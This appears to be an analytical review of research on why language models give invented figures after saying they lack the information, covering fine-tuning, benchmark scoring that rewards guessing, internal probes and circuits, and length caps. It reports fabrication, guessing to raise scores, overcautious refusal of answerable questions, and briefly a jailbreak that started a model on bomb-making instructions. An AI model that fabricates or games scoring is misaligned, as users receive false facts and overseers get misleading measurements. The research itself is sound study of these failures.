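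The detector's errors matter more, and they mostly make the original model look worse than it was. Two people independently checked a sample of outputs. They agreed that 54 summaries contained no invented currency amount, but the detector flagged 7 of these (13.0%). Six of the seven came from the original model, which had correctly copied a dollar amount from a real filing. That explains the odd 35% in the table. The detector missed only one of the 88 summaries in which both people found an invented amount. So the original model's true rate is probably close to zero, and the rates for the tuned models are about right.

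The most revealing result is which figures the tuned models wrote. The same ones kept turning up in summaries of unrelated texts, while the original model used none of them:

| Phrase | Tuned on financial writing | Tuned on writing, concepts and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97% | 80% |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 50% |
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 138 million" | 18% | 27% |
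| "USD 1033 million" | 28% | 0% |

In one case, the input was a passage from an Nvidia filing that reported a 142% rise in data-center revenue but gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The version tuned on financial writing gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. The version with calculation training also gave USD 1.3 billion, and it changed the data-center growth to 14%.

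Li and Liu call this template injection. They think the tuned models had stopped condensing the text and started writing a typical financial summary, which includes a revenue figure, a growth rate and a cash flow figure. On a five-point scale, the version tuned on financial writing improved from 3.8 to 4.9 at listing key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 at listing risk factors, while its summary score fell from 4.7 to 1.6. This pattern is what one would expect from a model that had learned the form of financial documents very well, though the scores rest on only 10 samples per task.

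Li and Liu also conclude that the calculation exercises made the problem worse. The third model had seen 3.5 times as much data as the second, so they trained a fourth on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented currency amounts in 64.6% of summaries, compared with 90.8% for the third model, which was trained on mixed data. They attribute the 26.2-point gap to the added material. The fourth model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of room, but they hold that the gap doesn't depend on this flaw. However, the repetition left less space for invented figures, which lowered the fourth model's rate and widened the gap. Without the repetition, the gap might be much smaller. Only the comparison between the second model (82.5%) and the third avoids this flaw, and those two were trained on different amounts of data. The added material also included concept questions, so even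 a comparison without these problems wouldn't isolate the effect of the calculations.

A harder problem for the second premise is that Li and Liu don't trace the stock values to particular training examples. If the training summaries contained amounts that were missing from the texts they summarised, then the models learned to add unsupported amounts, as the first premise would predict, and the study provides little evidence about document forms. An experiment could separate these explanations by using only training summaries whose figures all appeared in their inputs. If the tuned model still wrote "operating cash flow of USD" for texts with no cash flow in them, the form would be the more likely cause.

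*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of software that extracts data from medical papers, describes a similar problem in models fine-tuned on reports of randomised trials. When given papers that weren't about trials, these models invented the kind of details a trial report would have. The review also mentions models without this fine-tuning that made up participant numbers, so fine-tuning on one type of document can strengthen the tendency to invent details without being its only source.

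The financial study did not count disclaimers, so its rates cover all invented figures, not just those that follow a disclaimer. It does suggest how the figure in the revenue answer might arise. A model tuned on company profiles learns that a profile has a revenue line, and once it has written "Its 2019 revenue was about $", a default figure is an easy continuation. An evaluator can check for this with little effort by asking the model for the revenue of fifty unrelated companies and seeing whether $4.2 million comes up more than once.

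### Scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know"

The third premise is that most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so only a guess has some chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed in the 2025 preprint, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

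Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

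On most benchmarks, t = 0 and there is no penalty for a wrong answer. The expected score from guessing is then p, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the model's expected score. If its guess at the company's revenue has a 2% chance of being marked correct, the model gains 0.02 points on average by guessing.

With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 here.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 60% it should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The revenue guess has an expected score of 0.02 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.92.

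Kalai and colleagues then tried to show that the scoring affects which models developers would choose. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors with this safeguard but also lost accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

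They also added the scoring to the prompt, in an equivalent version that gives partial credit for abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question. The scoring in the prompt evidently doesn't fully explain the guessing. Either training has made guessing hard to suppress, or the models poorly estimate their chances of being correct.

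A benchmark measures a model but doesn't change its weights, and in OpenAI's explanation of the work, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that the effect is indirect, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores. This is a plausible account of how a large laboratory behaves, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

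The evidence is more direct when the scoring is part of training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which "I don't know" earns its own reward. Changing that reward shifted the balance between correct and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So the incentive works as Kalai and colleagues expect when models are trained on it.

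When a small team fine-tunes on examples alone, the scoring argument applies mainly to the parent model, which someone else has trained and selected. Li and Liu's parent model invented almost no amounts before they tuned it. A reward for guessing during their own training therefore did not cause the 82.5% in their study.

### Two rewards, or a stock opening

Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why a model would invent a figure such as "$4.2 million", but not why it would first write "I don't have access to this company's accounts". They sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and leave hedged answers such as "I would guess..." for later work.

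One hypothesis is that raters who value candour reward the disclaimer and graders who want an answer reward the figure, so an answer with both can score well with each. To see when this works, suppose the rater gives 1 point for admitting ignorance and the grader scores the figure as before, with a 2% chance that the figure is right.

| Answer | Total with no penalty for errors | Total with a 3-point penalty |
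|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 1 | 1 |
| Bare fabrication | 0.02 | −2.92 |
| Disclaimer, then figure | 1.02 | −1.92 |

Without a penalty, the combined answer scores highest, though only by 0.02 points. In practice the margin might be much larger, because a rater who can't check a small company's revenue may give the figure full credit for looking helpful. With the penalty, abstention scores highest by a wide margin. Both answers that include a disclaimer get the same credit for candour, so the choice between them again depends on Kalai and colleagues' rule. But the penalty only works if the grader can tell that the figure is wrong.

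The hypothesis also requires the rater to still credit the disclaimer after seeing the $4.2 million figure, and the grader not to mark the answer down for the disclaimer. Some existing graders come close to this. AbstentionBench's judge can accept an answer with enough caveats as an abstention, and SimpleQA's template accepts a correct guess after a hedge. A developer who selected models on both benchmarks could unintentionally favour answers that combine a disclaimer with a figure. However, these are tests, and the hypothesis is about training rewards, which developers seldom publish.

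Evidence about human raters counts against this hypothesis. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on earlier work, notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were also more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals. If raters ignore or dislike admissions of ignorance, an invented figure scores highest without a disclaimer. The hypothesis therefore works only where developers have deliberately told raters, or a model that stands in for them, to reward such admissions.

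The rival account, which does not involve rewards, treats the disclaimer as a learned opening phrase that has little effect on what follows. Fine-tuning examples may often begin with "I don't have access to" or "As an AI", and the model learns to begin that way when a question resembles the ones in those examples. It then produces the content it has learned to give in such answers. A disclaimer could become as automatic as the phrase "operating cash flow of USD" did in Li and Liu's results, where the model wrote it in 97% of its summaries, largely regardless of the input.

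Becker and colleagues' results offer some further, indirect support. The training data for their three models contained equal numbers of refusals, and the rest of the data largely determined whether the models refused. This is compatible with a model keeping the wording of a disclaimer after other examples have undone its effect. The support is indirect because the researchers counted whole refusals, not disclaimers followed by claims.

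Both accounts can be true of the same model, since reinforcement learning might reward a hollow opening phrase and so preserve it. The most obvious experiment, forcing the model to begin with a disclaimer and checking whether it still gives a figure, therefore wouldn't settle much. It would measure how strongly the disclaimer affects what follows, and that effect might also be weak if separate rewards had trained the disclaimer and the figure.

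Changing the training would better distinguish the two hypotheses. A researcher could take one parent model whose fine-tuning examples never follow a disclaimer with a figure, and train four copies of it with reinforcement learning. The researcher would reward one copy for candour, one for giving a figure, one for both and one for neither, keeping everything else equal. If the two-rewards hypothesis is right, invented figures after a disclaimer should become common mainly in the copy rewarded for both, and that copy should abstain instead when the researcher adds a penalty for wrong figures. To test the rival hypothesis, the researcher would use only supervised fine-tuning and vary how many examples open with a disclaimer before giving a supported answer. If the rival is right, invented figures after a disclaimer should become more common as the number of such examples increases, even without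 rewards.

Control questions that the model can answer would also help show whether the disclaimer is only a stock opening. If it is, the model should still produce it when the user has pasted the company's accounts into the prompt, provided the question resembles those that came with disclaimers in training. A rater who values candour has no reason to reward a disclaimer there, because it would be false.

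Until someone runs such experiments, the more likely explanation depends on how a model was trained. If a small team tuned it on examples alone, the stock opening is the simpler explanation because it doesn't assume a reward that was absent from the training. The two-rewards hypothesis is more plausible for models trained with reinforcement learning that explicitly rewarded admitting ignorance. If a team tunes such a model further, the new model may inherit the habit, and the team can check by first asking the parent model the same unanswerable questions.

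## Whether the model registers that it does not know

If the disclaimer in the revenue answer is only a stock opening, it isn't evidence of what happened inside the model. The model might still have a signal of ignorance, meaning a pattern in its internal activity that differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Having that signal, disclaiming knowledge and withholding the figure are three separate things. A model that invents a figure after a disclaimer does the second without the third, and its answer alone doesn't show whether the signal led to the disclaimer.

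Research on honesty in language models usually divides it into two parts instead of three. Kusuma and colleagues separate self-knowledge, a model's grasp of the limits of its knowledge, from self-expression, its ability to give the right answer when it has the information. Neither part covers the revenue answer well, because the answer accurately says that the model does not know the figure and then gives one anyway.

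The uncertainty that models express is only loosely related to whether they are right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one, so a hedge is a weak warning. The models also attempted 471 questions that left out what they referred to. They first mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it in only 27 of those answers.

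### Reading a signal with a linear probe

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

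P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The researchers label a set of questions as answerable or unanswerable, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The language model's weights do not change, and the probe's output does not affect the model's answer.

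Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unanswerable question above a randomly chosen answerable one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedges separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

### A fine-tuned model that still carries the signal

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. This made the model much worse at declining to answer the unanswerable questions in FalseQA, which rest on false premises. The researchers then trained it further on examples that included "I don't know" answers, and it regained much of its lost honesty within 60 training steps. They took this speed as a hint that the underlying ability had survived.

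Shi and colleagues next trained probes on the fine-tuned model's hidden states, and these separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. They also trained probes on the original model and applied them, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. The AUROC stayed high, which it would not have done if fine-tuning had erased the pattern or moved it elsewhere among the 4,096 numbers. The same happened when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. They conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's expression of ignorance but left its awareness of it intact.

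The transfer result is good evidence that fine-tuning left the pattern in place, but much weaker evidence about what the pattern represents. Both models were given the same questions, so a probe that had only learned which words tend to appear in questions with false premises would transfer just as well.

### Restoring the original neurons

If the signal survives, a small repair might be enough to reconnect it to the model's answers. Shi and colleagues built one that resets some of the fine-tuned model's neurons to their original values. ("Neuron" here means one row of a weight matrix.) It works in four steps:

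1. Score each neuron's importance for honesty and for the fine-tuned task, using the average squared gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to that neuron's weights. A neuron gets high priority if it matters a lot for honesty and little for the task.
2. Take the top half of the neurons in each layer, then keep only the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed those neurons most.
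3. Reset the chosen neurons, which hold about 20% of the weights.
4. Adjust the reset weights so that each layer's output on honesty examples stays close to the original model's, even though the neighbouring neurons are still the fine-tuned ones.

The repair needs 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples. It took about four minutes, while retraining on 5,000 examples took about nine. The table shows averages over five honesty benchmarks. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are warranted. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

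| | F1 | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.65% |
| Retrained with "I don't know" examples | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.05% |
| Neurons restored | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.30% |

The repair does better than retraining on every measure. When the researchers reset randomly chosen neurons and kept the fourth step, the gap still reached 36.3 points, so nearly half of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right neurons.

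F1 is a generous measure here. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that refused everything would score 66.7. On FalseQA, one of the comparison methods scored 67.05 with a refusal gap of 2.28 points, which is almost exactly what refusing everything would produce. If FalseQA is balanced, as that score suggests, then the F1 and the gap together determine both refusal rates:

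| FalseQA | F1 | Refusal gap (points) | Implied refusals, unanswerable | Implied refusals, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 56.5 | 23.3 | 50% | 26% |
| Retrained with "I don't know" examples | 68.6 | 20.9 | 86% | 65% |
| Neurons restored | 68.3 | 17.6 | 89% | 71% |

On FalseQA, both treatments made the model refuse far more questions of both kinds, and it became slightly worse at telling them apart. The researchers also trained their probes on this benchmark and saw honesty return there within 60 steps. A model can learn to refuse more often in 60 steps without using any internal signal that it does not know the answer, so the quick recovery is weak evidence that such a signal survived. On the other four benchmarks, the repair widened the gap between the two kinds of question by 9 to 22 points, which is harder to explain as general caution.

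Even there, we can't tell from the repair's success what fine-tuning had broken. Putting back the original weights could restore either a lost signal or a lost link between the signal and the answer. The refusal rates would look the same in both cases, and only the probes distinguish them.

The benchmarks are also quite different from the revenue question. Their questions involve false premises, concepts that don't exist and problems nobody has solved. Kusuma and colleagues point out that such datasets leave out ordinary factual questions whose answers a model never saw in training. The question about a small company's 2019 revenue is of this kind. Somebody knows the answer, and nothing in the question's wording shows that the model doesn't.

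### The margin between answering and abstaining

A probe shows what researchers can read from a model, which may be different from what determines its answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured something closer to the decision itself. They used the scores from which a model computes the probabilities for its first token. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "I" (for "I don't know"), "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The margin is

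Δ = score of the top answering token − score of the top abstaining token

Suppose that after the revenue question the top answering token is "Its", with a score of 14.2, and the top abstaining token is "I", with 12.9. The margin is 1.3, so the model leans towards answering. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, which makes "Its" about 3.7 times as likely as "I". If fine-tuning raised the score of "I" to 15.0, the margin would be −0.8 and the model would lean towards abstaining.

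They computed the margin for ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights, two each from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. The questions came from three datasets: KUQ, which asks about things nobody knows; SQuAD 2.0, where a passage doesn't contain the answer; and MuSiQue, whose creators removed one of several supporting documents. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). Yet the models leaned towards an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

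Much of the difference between the models in that average is a difference in general caution, which reduces unsupported answers but increases wrong abstentions. Qwen 3.5 9B leaned towards answering only 11% of the unanswerable questions, the lowest share of the ten models, but it also leaned towards abstaining on 45% of the answerable ones. Gemma 3 4B leaned towards answering 41% of the unanswerable questions, the highest share, and towards abstaining on 25% of the answerable ones.

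### Early pushes and late corrections

The final scores are a sum of contributions from all the model's components, so the researchers could look for the ones that raise or lower the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to each promising component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them, and noted which gates resisted. The components with those gates made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Nguyen and colleagues call them the commit-abstain circuit and divide them into commitment-promoting and abstention-promoting components.

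Contributions towards answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ended up abstaining. After that, the margin in favour of answering fell sharply when the model correctly abstained. When it wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to make the model abstain. The researchers conclude that early components push towards an answer and that later corrections are often too weak to reverse it.

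The timing is fairly convincing, but the labels are less so. The gates sort components by whether keeping them open helps separate answerable from unanswerable questions. A component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and lowers the margin by 2 on unanswerable ones makes the correction a model needs. By the paper's derivation, though, it would count as commitment-promoting, because its contribution is higher on answerable questions (0 versus −2). This might explain why removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, a result the researchers call counterintuitive.

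The components labelled abstention-promoting seem to suppress answers in general, not only unsupported ones. Tripling their output reduced the rate at which the models answered unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying it by 1,000 didn't eliminate the unsupported answers. The late corrections may therefore be poorly targeted as well as weak, in which case strengthening them would mostly make the model refuse more.

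The components contained more information than the margin used. A small classifier given each component's contribution separately made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it cut wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier given the same number of components from outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time. The gain was largest on KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 92.3%. KUQ's unanswerable questions concern unsolved problems and future events, so their wording may well have helped the classifier.

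### What the margin counts as an abstention

The revenue answer opens with "I", one of the 17 abstaining tokens. A model about to write that answer would have a negative margin, and the study would record an abstention before the $4.2 million figure appeared.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the margin against full answers of up to 256 tokens, and the two agreed in 97.6% of cases. But they labelled the full answers by pattern-matching, and they don't report checking whether a figure followed a disclaimer. Pattern-matching may also have classified the revenue answer as an abstention, so the two measures could agree and both be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say that in most of the disagreements a model began with an answer and then abstained, the opposite order from the revenue answer. The human annotators who validated the 17 tokens saw each one with only the next ten tokens, about enough for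 "I don't have access to this company's accounts" but not for the figure.

The 27% is therefore best read as the share of unanswerable questions on which a model leaned towards answering without a disclaimer. The share that ended with an invented answer could be higher. The paper offers an explanation of fabrication without a disclaimer, but not of what happens after a model has begun to abstain.

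### Circuits for familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more specific mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default for any question leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays active for an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

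The circuit can also misfire without interference. If a name is familiar but the model has learned nothing else about the person, the known-entity features may still suppress the default, and the model invents an answer. A company that appears often in a fine-tuning set without its accounts could plausibly cause the same misfire.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals for known and unknown entities. They identified the signals in a model with only pretraining, then used them to make the chat version refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. This suggests that chat training connected an existing recognition mechanism to refusals. Later fine-tuning might weaken that connection, which would fit Shi and colleagues' account, though neither study followed this mechanism through further fine-tuning.

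A misfire explains a bare fabrication more easily than it explains the revenue answer, where the model begins by declining. Another case from Anthropic may be closer. Researchers tricked the model into starting to give bomb-making instructions, and features that favour grammatical, consistent text kept it going until the end of the sentence, when it switched to a refusal. If a model can change course at the start of a new sentence, the full stop after "accounts" could allow the reverse switch, from declining to answering. This is speculation, since Anthropic's example shows only a switch from compliance to refusal.

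### Whether a probe reads ignorance or wording

Probe results may reflect the words in the questions rather than whether the model registers that it does not know. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examined SelfAware, one of the benchmarks in the neuron-restoring study. Probes on hidden states reach an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on this benchmark, but a classifier that used only which words each question contained, and no language model, reached 0.87. The answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects, so most of the apparent signal is available from the text.

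*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that the signal carries over well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, such as a passage lacking the answer. A probe trained on unsolved scientific problems might therefore be of little use for questions about a company's revenue. In multi-turn conversations, a probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but a classifier based on word counts in the user's messages did just as well.

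Researchers who use probes to compare a parent model with its fine-tuned version could also mistake the effects of LoRA training itself for a change in honesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to train one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes told the two copies' hidden states apart almost perfectly, but they also separated two copies trained on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, with scores of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated the honest and dishonest copies also failed on rephrased questions, where its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

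Shi and colleagues' probes distinguish between questions within one model at a time, so the fingerprint can't explain their result. The failure on rephrased questions is a more relevant concern, and an evaluator can easily test for it by rewording the questions and rerunning the same probe.

There is also good evidence that some probes detect more than wording. *No Answer Needed* (2025) compared probes that predict, from the question alone, whether a model will answer correctly with a classifier built on a separate representation of the question's text. The text classifier was slightly better on the dataset it was trained on and clearly worse on new ones. Instead of training a probe, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones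 and scored new questions by how far they lay along the resulting direction. This simpler method's detection rate for unanswerable questions fell by 7.4% on new datasets, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. A method with fewer adjustable weights is less able to memorise the quirks of one dataset.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A signal that researchers can read may not influence what the model writes. To test whether it does, they have to change the signal and see whether the answers change. When Lavi and colleagues added their direction to the hidden states strongly enough, the models abstained in 96% of cases. When they removed it, the models became more likely to answer from passages that didn't contain the answer. The first result partly reflects how they chose the direction, since they had picked, from many candidates, the one that most raised the probability of the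 word "unanswerable". The removal is better evidence that the models ordinarily rely on the direction. Zolfaghari tried the same kind of intervention and got no reliable effect either way, because changes large enough to have an effect often reduced the text to repeated fragments.

Models that handle images also show a gap between signal and action. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that their hidden states clearly separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but their answers do not reflect this distinction. Training the models to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining, and then to follow that choice, substantially improved their results.

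Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that a false association can produce hidden states similar to those for a true fact. This matters particularly for fine-tuned models. If $4.2 million is a stock figure like the ones in Li and Liu's summaries, the model may produce it through ordinary recall and may have no internal signal that it does not know the real number.

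A signal could therefore be present at the start of the revenue answer and gone by the time the figure appears. Most of these studies measure the signal before the model writes anything. To study fabrication after a disclaimer, it is more useful to measure it right after "accounts.", where the model chooses between the stop token and "Its". A researcher could compare the scores of those two tokens for companies whose revenue the model has learned and companies whose revenue it hasn't, keeping the question and the disclaimer identical. If the scores differ, the model still has usable information at that point. If strengthening the signal there then makes the model stop, the model has the signal but doesn't normally act on it. If the scores don't differ, the disclaimer has probably become a stock phrase.

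## How length limits change the observed rate

If a hard cap cuts off the revenue answer just after its disclaimer, the transcript looks like an abstention, even if the model would have gone on to invent a figure.

A model told to "answer in one sentence" may abstain, but it may also drop the disclaimer and give only the figure. Developers sometimes combine such an instruction with a cap on output length, and then either could be responsible for a lower rate.

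No published study appears to have varied a hard cap on output length and counted invented figures after a disclaimer. The nearest evidence concerns satirical questions, summaries, impossible programming requests and biographies, and its findings conflict.

### What a hard cap leaves out

Suppose an evaluator asks a fine-tuned model 200 unanswerable revenue questions with no cap, and 60 of the answers contain an invented figure after a disclaimer. The evaluator notes the token at which each figure begins. From this single set of answers, they can work out the rate that any cap would have produced:

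| Cap (tokens) | Answers whose figure has begun | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 3% |
| 80 | 24 | 12% |
| 160 | 48 | 24% |
| 400 | 60 | 30% |

The model is the same in every row. The 3% correctly measures how often the first 40 tokens contain an invented figure, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model invents revenues. Raising the cap can only add figures to the count, so the capped rate can't exceed the full rate, unless the grader doesn't count figures the model later withdraws. In that case, a cap could cut off the withdrawal and leave the figure in the count.

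This calculation works because a capped answer is the opening of a longer one. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) used the same method in an experiment on models' memory, scoring the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of each output. On one test, 248 of 348 outputs from the model Gemma 4 26B-A4B reached the 40-token limit and 60 reached the 256-token limit. The extra room made none of the other answers correct, so the total was 84 at both limits. A cap can therefore cut off most answers without changing the score. That is less likely when counting figures after a disclaimer, because by definition they can't begin until the disclaimer ends.

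A fixed cap can also make one model look better than another that invents figures just as often. Suppose retraining lengthens the model's apology by 40 tokens but the same 60 figures still follow it. Under a cap of 80 tokens, the evaluator sees only the 6 figures that used to begin by token 40, so the observed rate drops from 12% to 3%. The developer could report a 75% reduction even though the model invents as many revenues as before. A model retrained to give a shorter disclaimer would look worse for the same reason.

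The starting points also depend on the questions. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), models that describe images began hallucinating earlier in their answers when the researchers cropped the images to about a third of their area, or added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that in long summaries, such as those of 800 words, unfaithful statements concentrate towards the end, where a cap would remove them. Starting points measured on one set of prompts therefore may not hold for another.

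### What the missing text could contain

Often the evaluator has only the capped answers. In the example, a cap of 80 tokens leaves 24 answers with a figure, 86 that finished without one, and 90 that the cap cut off before any figure appeared. Perhaps none of those 90 would have gone on to a figure, or perhaps all of them would. The full rate therefore lies between

24/200 = 12% and (24 + 90)/200 = 57%.

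In the uncapped run, 36 of the 90 go on to invent a revenue figure, which brings the rate to 30%. An evaluator who reports only the 12% is assuming that none of the 90 would.

Excluding the 90 unfinished answers gives 24/110, or about 22%, which is accurate only if those answers would contain figures as often as the rest. In the example they would contain them more often, in 36 of 90 cases (40%), so 22% is too low. This pattern is plausible in practice, since a model can abstain in one sentence, while an answer with an invented figure tends to be longer.

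Finishing some of the answers gives a much more precise estimate. If the evaluator lets a random 30 of the 90 continue and 12 produce a figure, the estimate for all 90 is 36, which brings the total back to 60 of 200. The margin of error is about 6 or 7 percentage points, compared with bounds 45 points apart. The evaluator should continue the saved text where possible, because a new answer to the same question may differ.

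*GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding models, shows that even very large caps can affect a score. Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.0 with a cap of 250,000 tokens, 3.2 points higher than its calculated score with a cap of 128,000. The score was 71.8 when only attempts that produced code were counted. Many runs that reached the cutoff already contained a complete solution. A revenue answer can likewise reach the cap after giving the $4.2 million figure, so an evaluator should check what a cut-off answer contains before treating it as missing.

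### Reasoning that uses up the limit

In their study of impossible programming requests, Dasu and colleagues gave nearly all their models 16,384 output tokens for reasoning and answer combined. MiniMax-M3 used them all on 28 of 361 requests without giving an answer. Its reasoning was coherent, not looping, and ran to as many as 78,000 characters. In several cases, the model had just said it would write its final response when the tokens ran out. Eight of the 28 requests were solvable controls, so running out of tokens wasn't a reliable sign that the model had recognised an impossible task.

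The judge, which was also given the note explaining why each request was impossible, often labelled empty answers as refusals. The researchers instead counted them as hallucinations of the degenerate type, since the user receives nothing useful. They estimate that this raised MiniMax-M3's hallucination rate by about five points compared with judging only the finished responses. MiniMax-M3 still had the lowest rate of the 17 models.

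When Dasu and colleagues reran the 28 requests with a limit of 131,072 tokens, 23 finished, the longest after 45,977 tokens. The other five used up the larger limit too. They also reran 10 requests on which a second model, MiniMax-M2.7, had run out of tokens. Of the nine answers they had labelled degenerate, six became refusals. The original limit had hidden these refusals, which made the reported hallucination rate too high. In the revenue example, the limit hides invented figures, so the rate is too low. The direction of the error depends on what the missing text would have contained and how the evaluator scores its absence. If Dasu and colleagues had kept the judge's labels, the same empty answers would have made the models look more cautious.

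A comparison can still hold when a few answers are missing. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), 27 of 1,500 requests to MiniMax M2.5 came back empty because the model's reasoning repeated one paragraph until it hit the provider's limit. The researchers reran them with more random token sampling, and 25 finished. They then repeated every planned comparison without the 27, and none changed in direction or statistical significance. This check works well when 1.8% of the answers are missing, but it would be far less reassuring in the revenue example, where 45% are missing.

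### The model that repeated itself

A model can also use up its output on text that contains no invented figures. The financial model that Li and Liu tuned on 3,500 examples of financial writing often did this by repeating a single sentence. Its rate of invented currency amounts was 64.6%, which was 17.9 points lower than that of the version tuned on about 1,000 examples.

Li and Liu saw the repetition in all 27 outputs they inspected for synthetic texts, but only occasionally in outputs for real company filings. The repeated sentence mostly came from the source and was accurate. They call this "omission by repetition".

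They also describe the 17.9 points as a lower bound on the improvement in restraint, but it seems to be an upper bound. If repetition kept some invented amounts out of the summaries, the real improvement is smaller than 17.9 points and could be zero or negative. The share of summaries with vaguer unsupported claims, such as "revenue increased", rose from 3.8% to 9.6%, although the detector for these claims is less reliable than the one for currency amounts.

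Li and Liu suggest a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. It needs no retraining, so an evaluator could apply it to the same model and measure the rate again. If the rate rose back to around 82.5%, repetition would explain the apparent improvement. If it stayed near 64.6%, the extra training probably made the model somewhat less likely to invent figures.

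### When the prompt asks for a short answer

With a brevity instruction, the model has several ways to shorten the revenue answer:

| Short answer | What has gone |
|---|---|
| "I don't have access to this company's accounts." | The figure |
| "About $4.2 million." | The disclaimer |
| "I can't see its accounts, but about $4.2 million." | Only some words |

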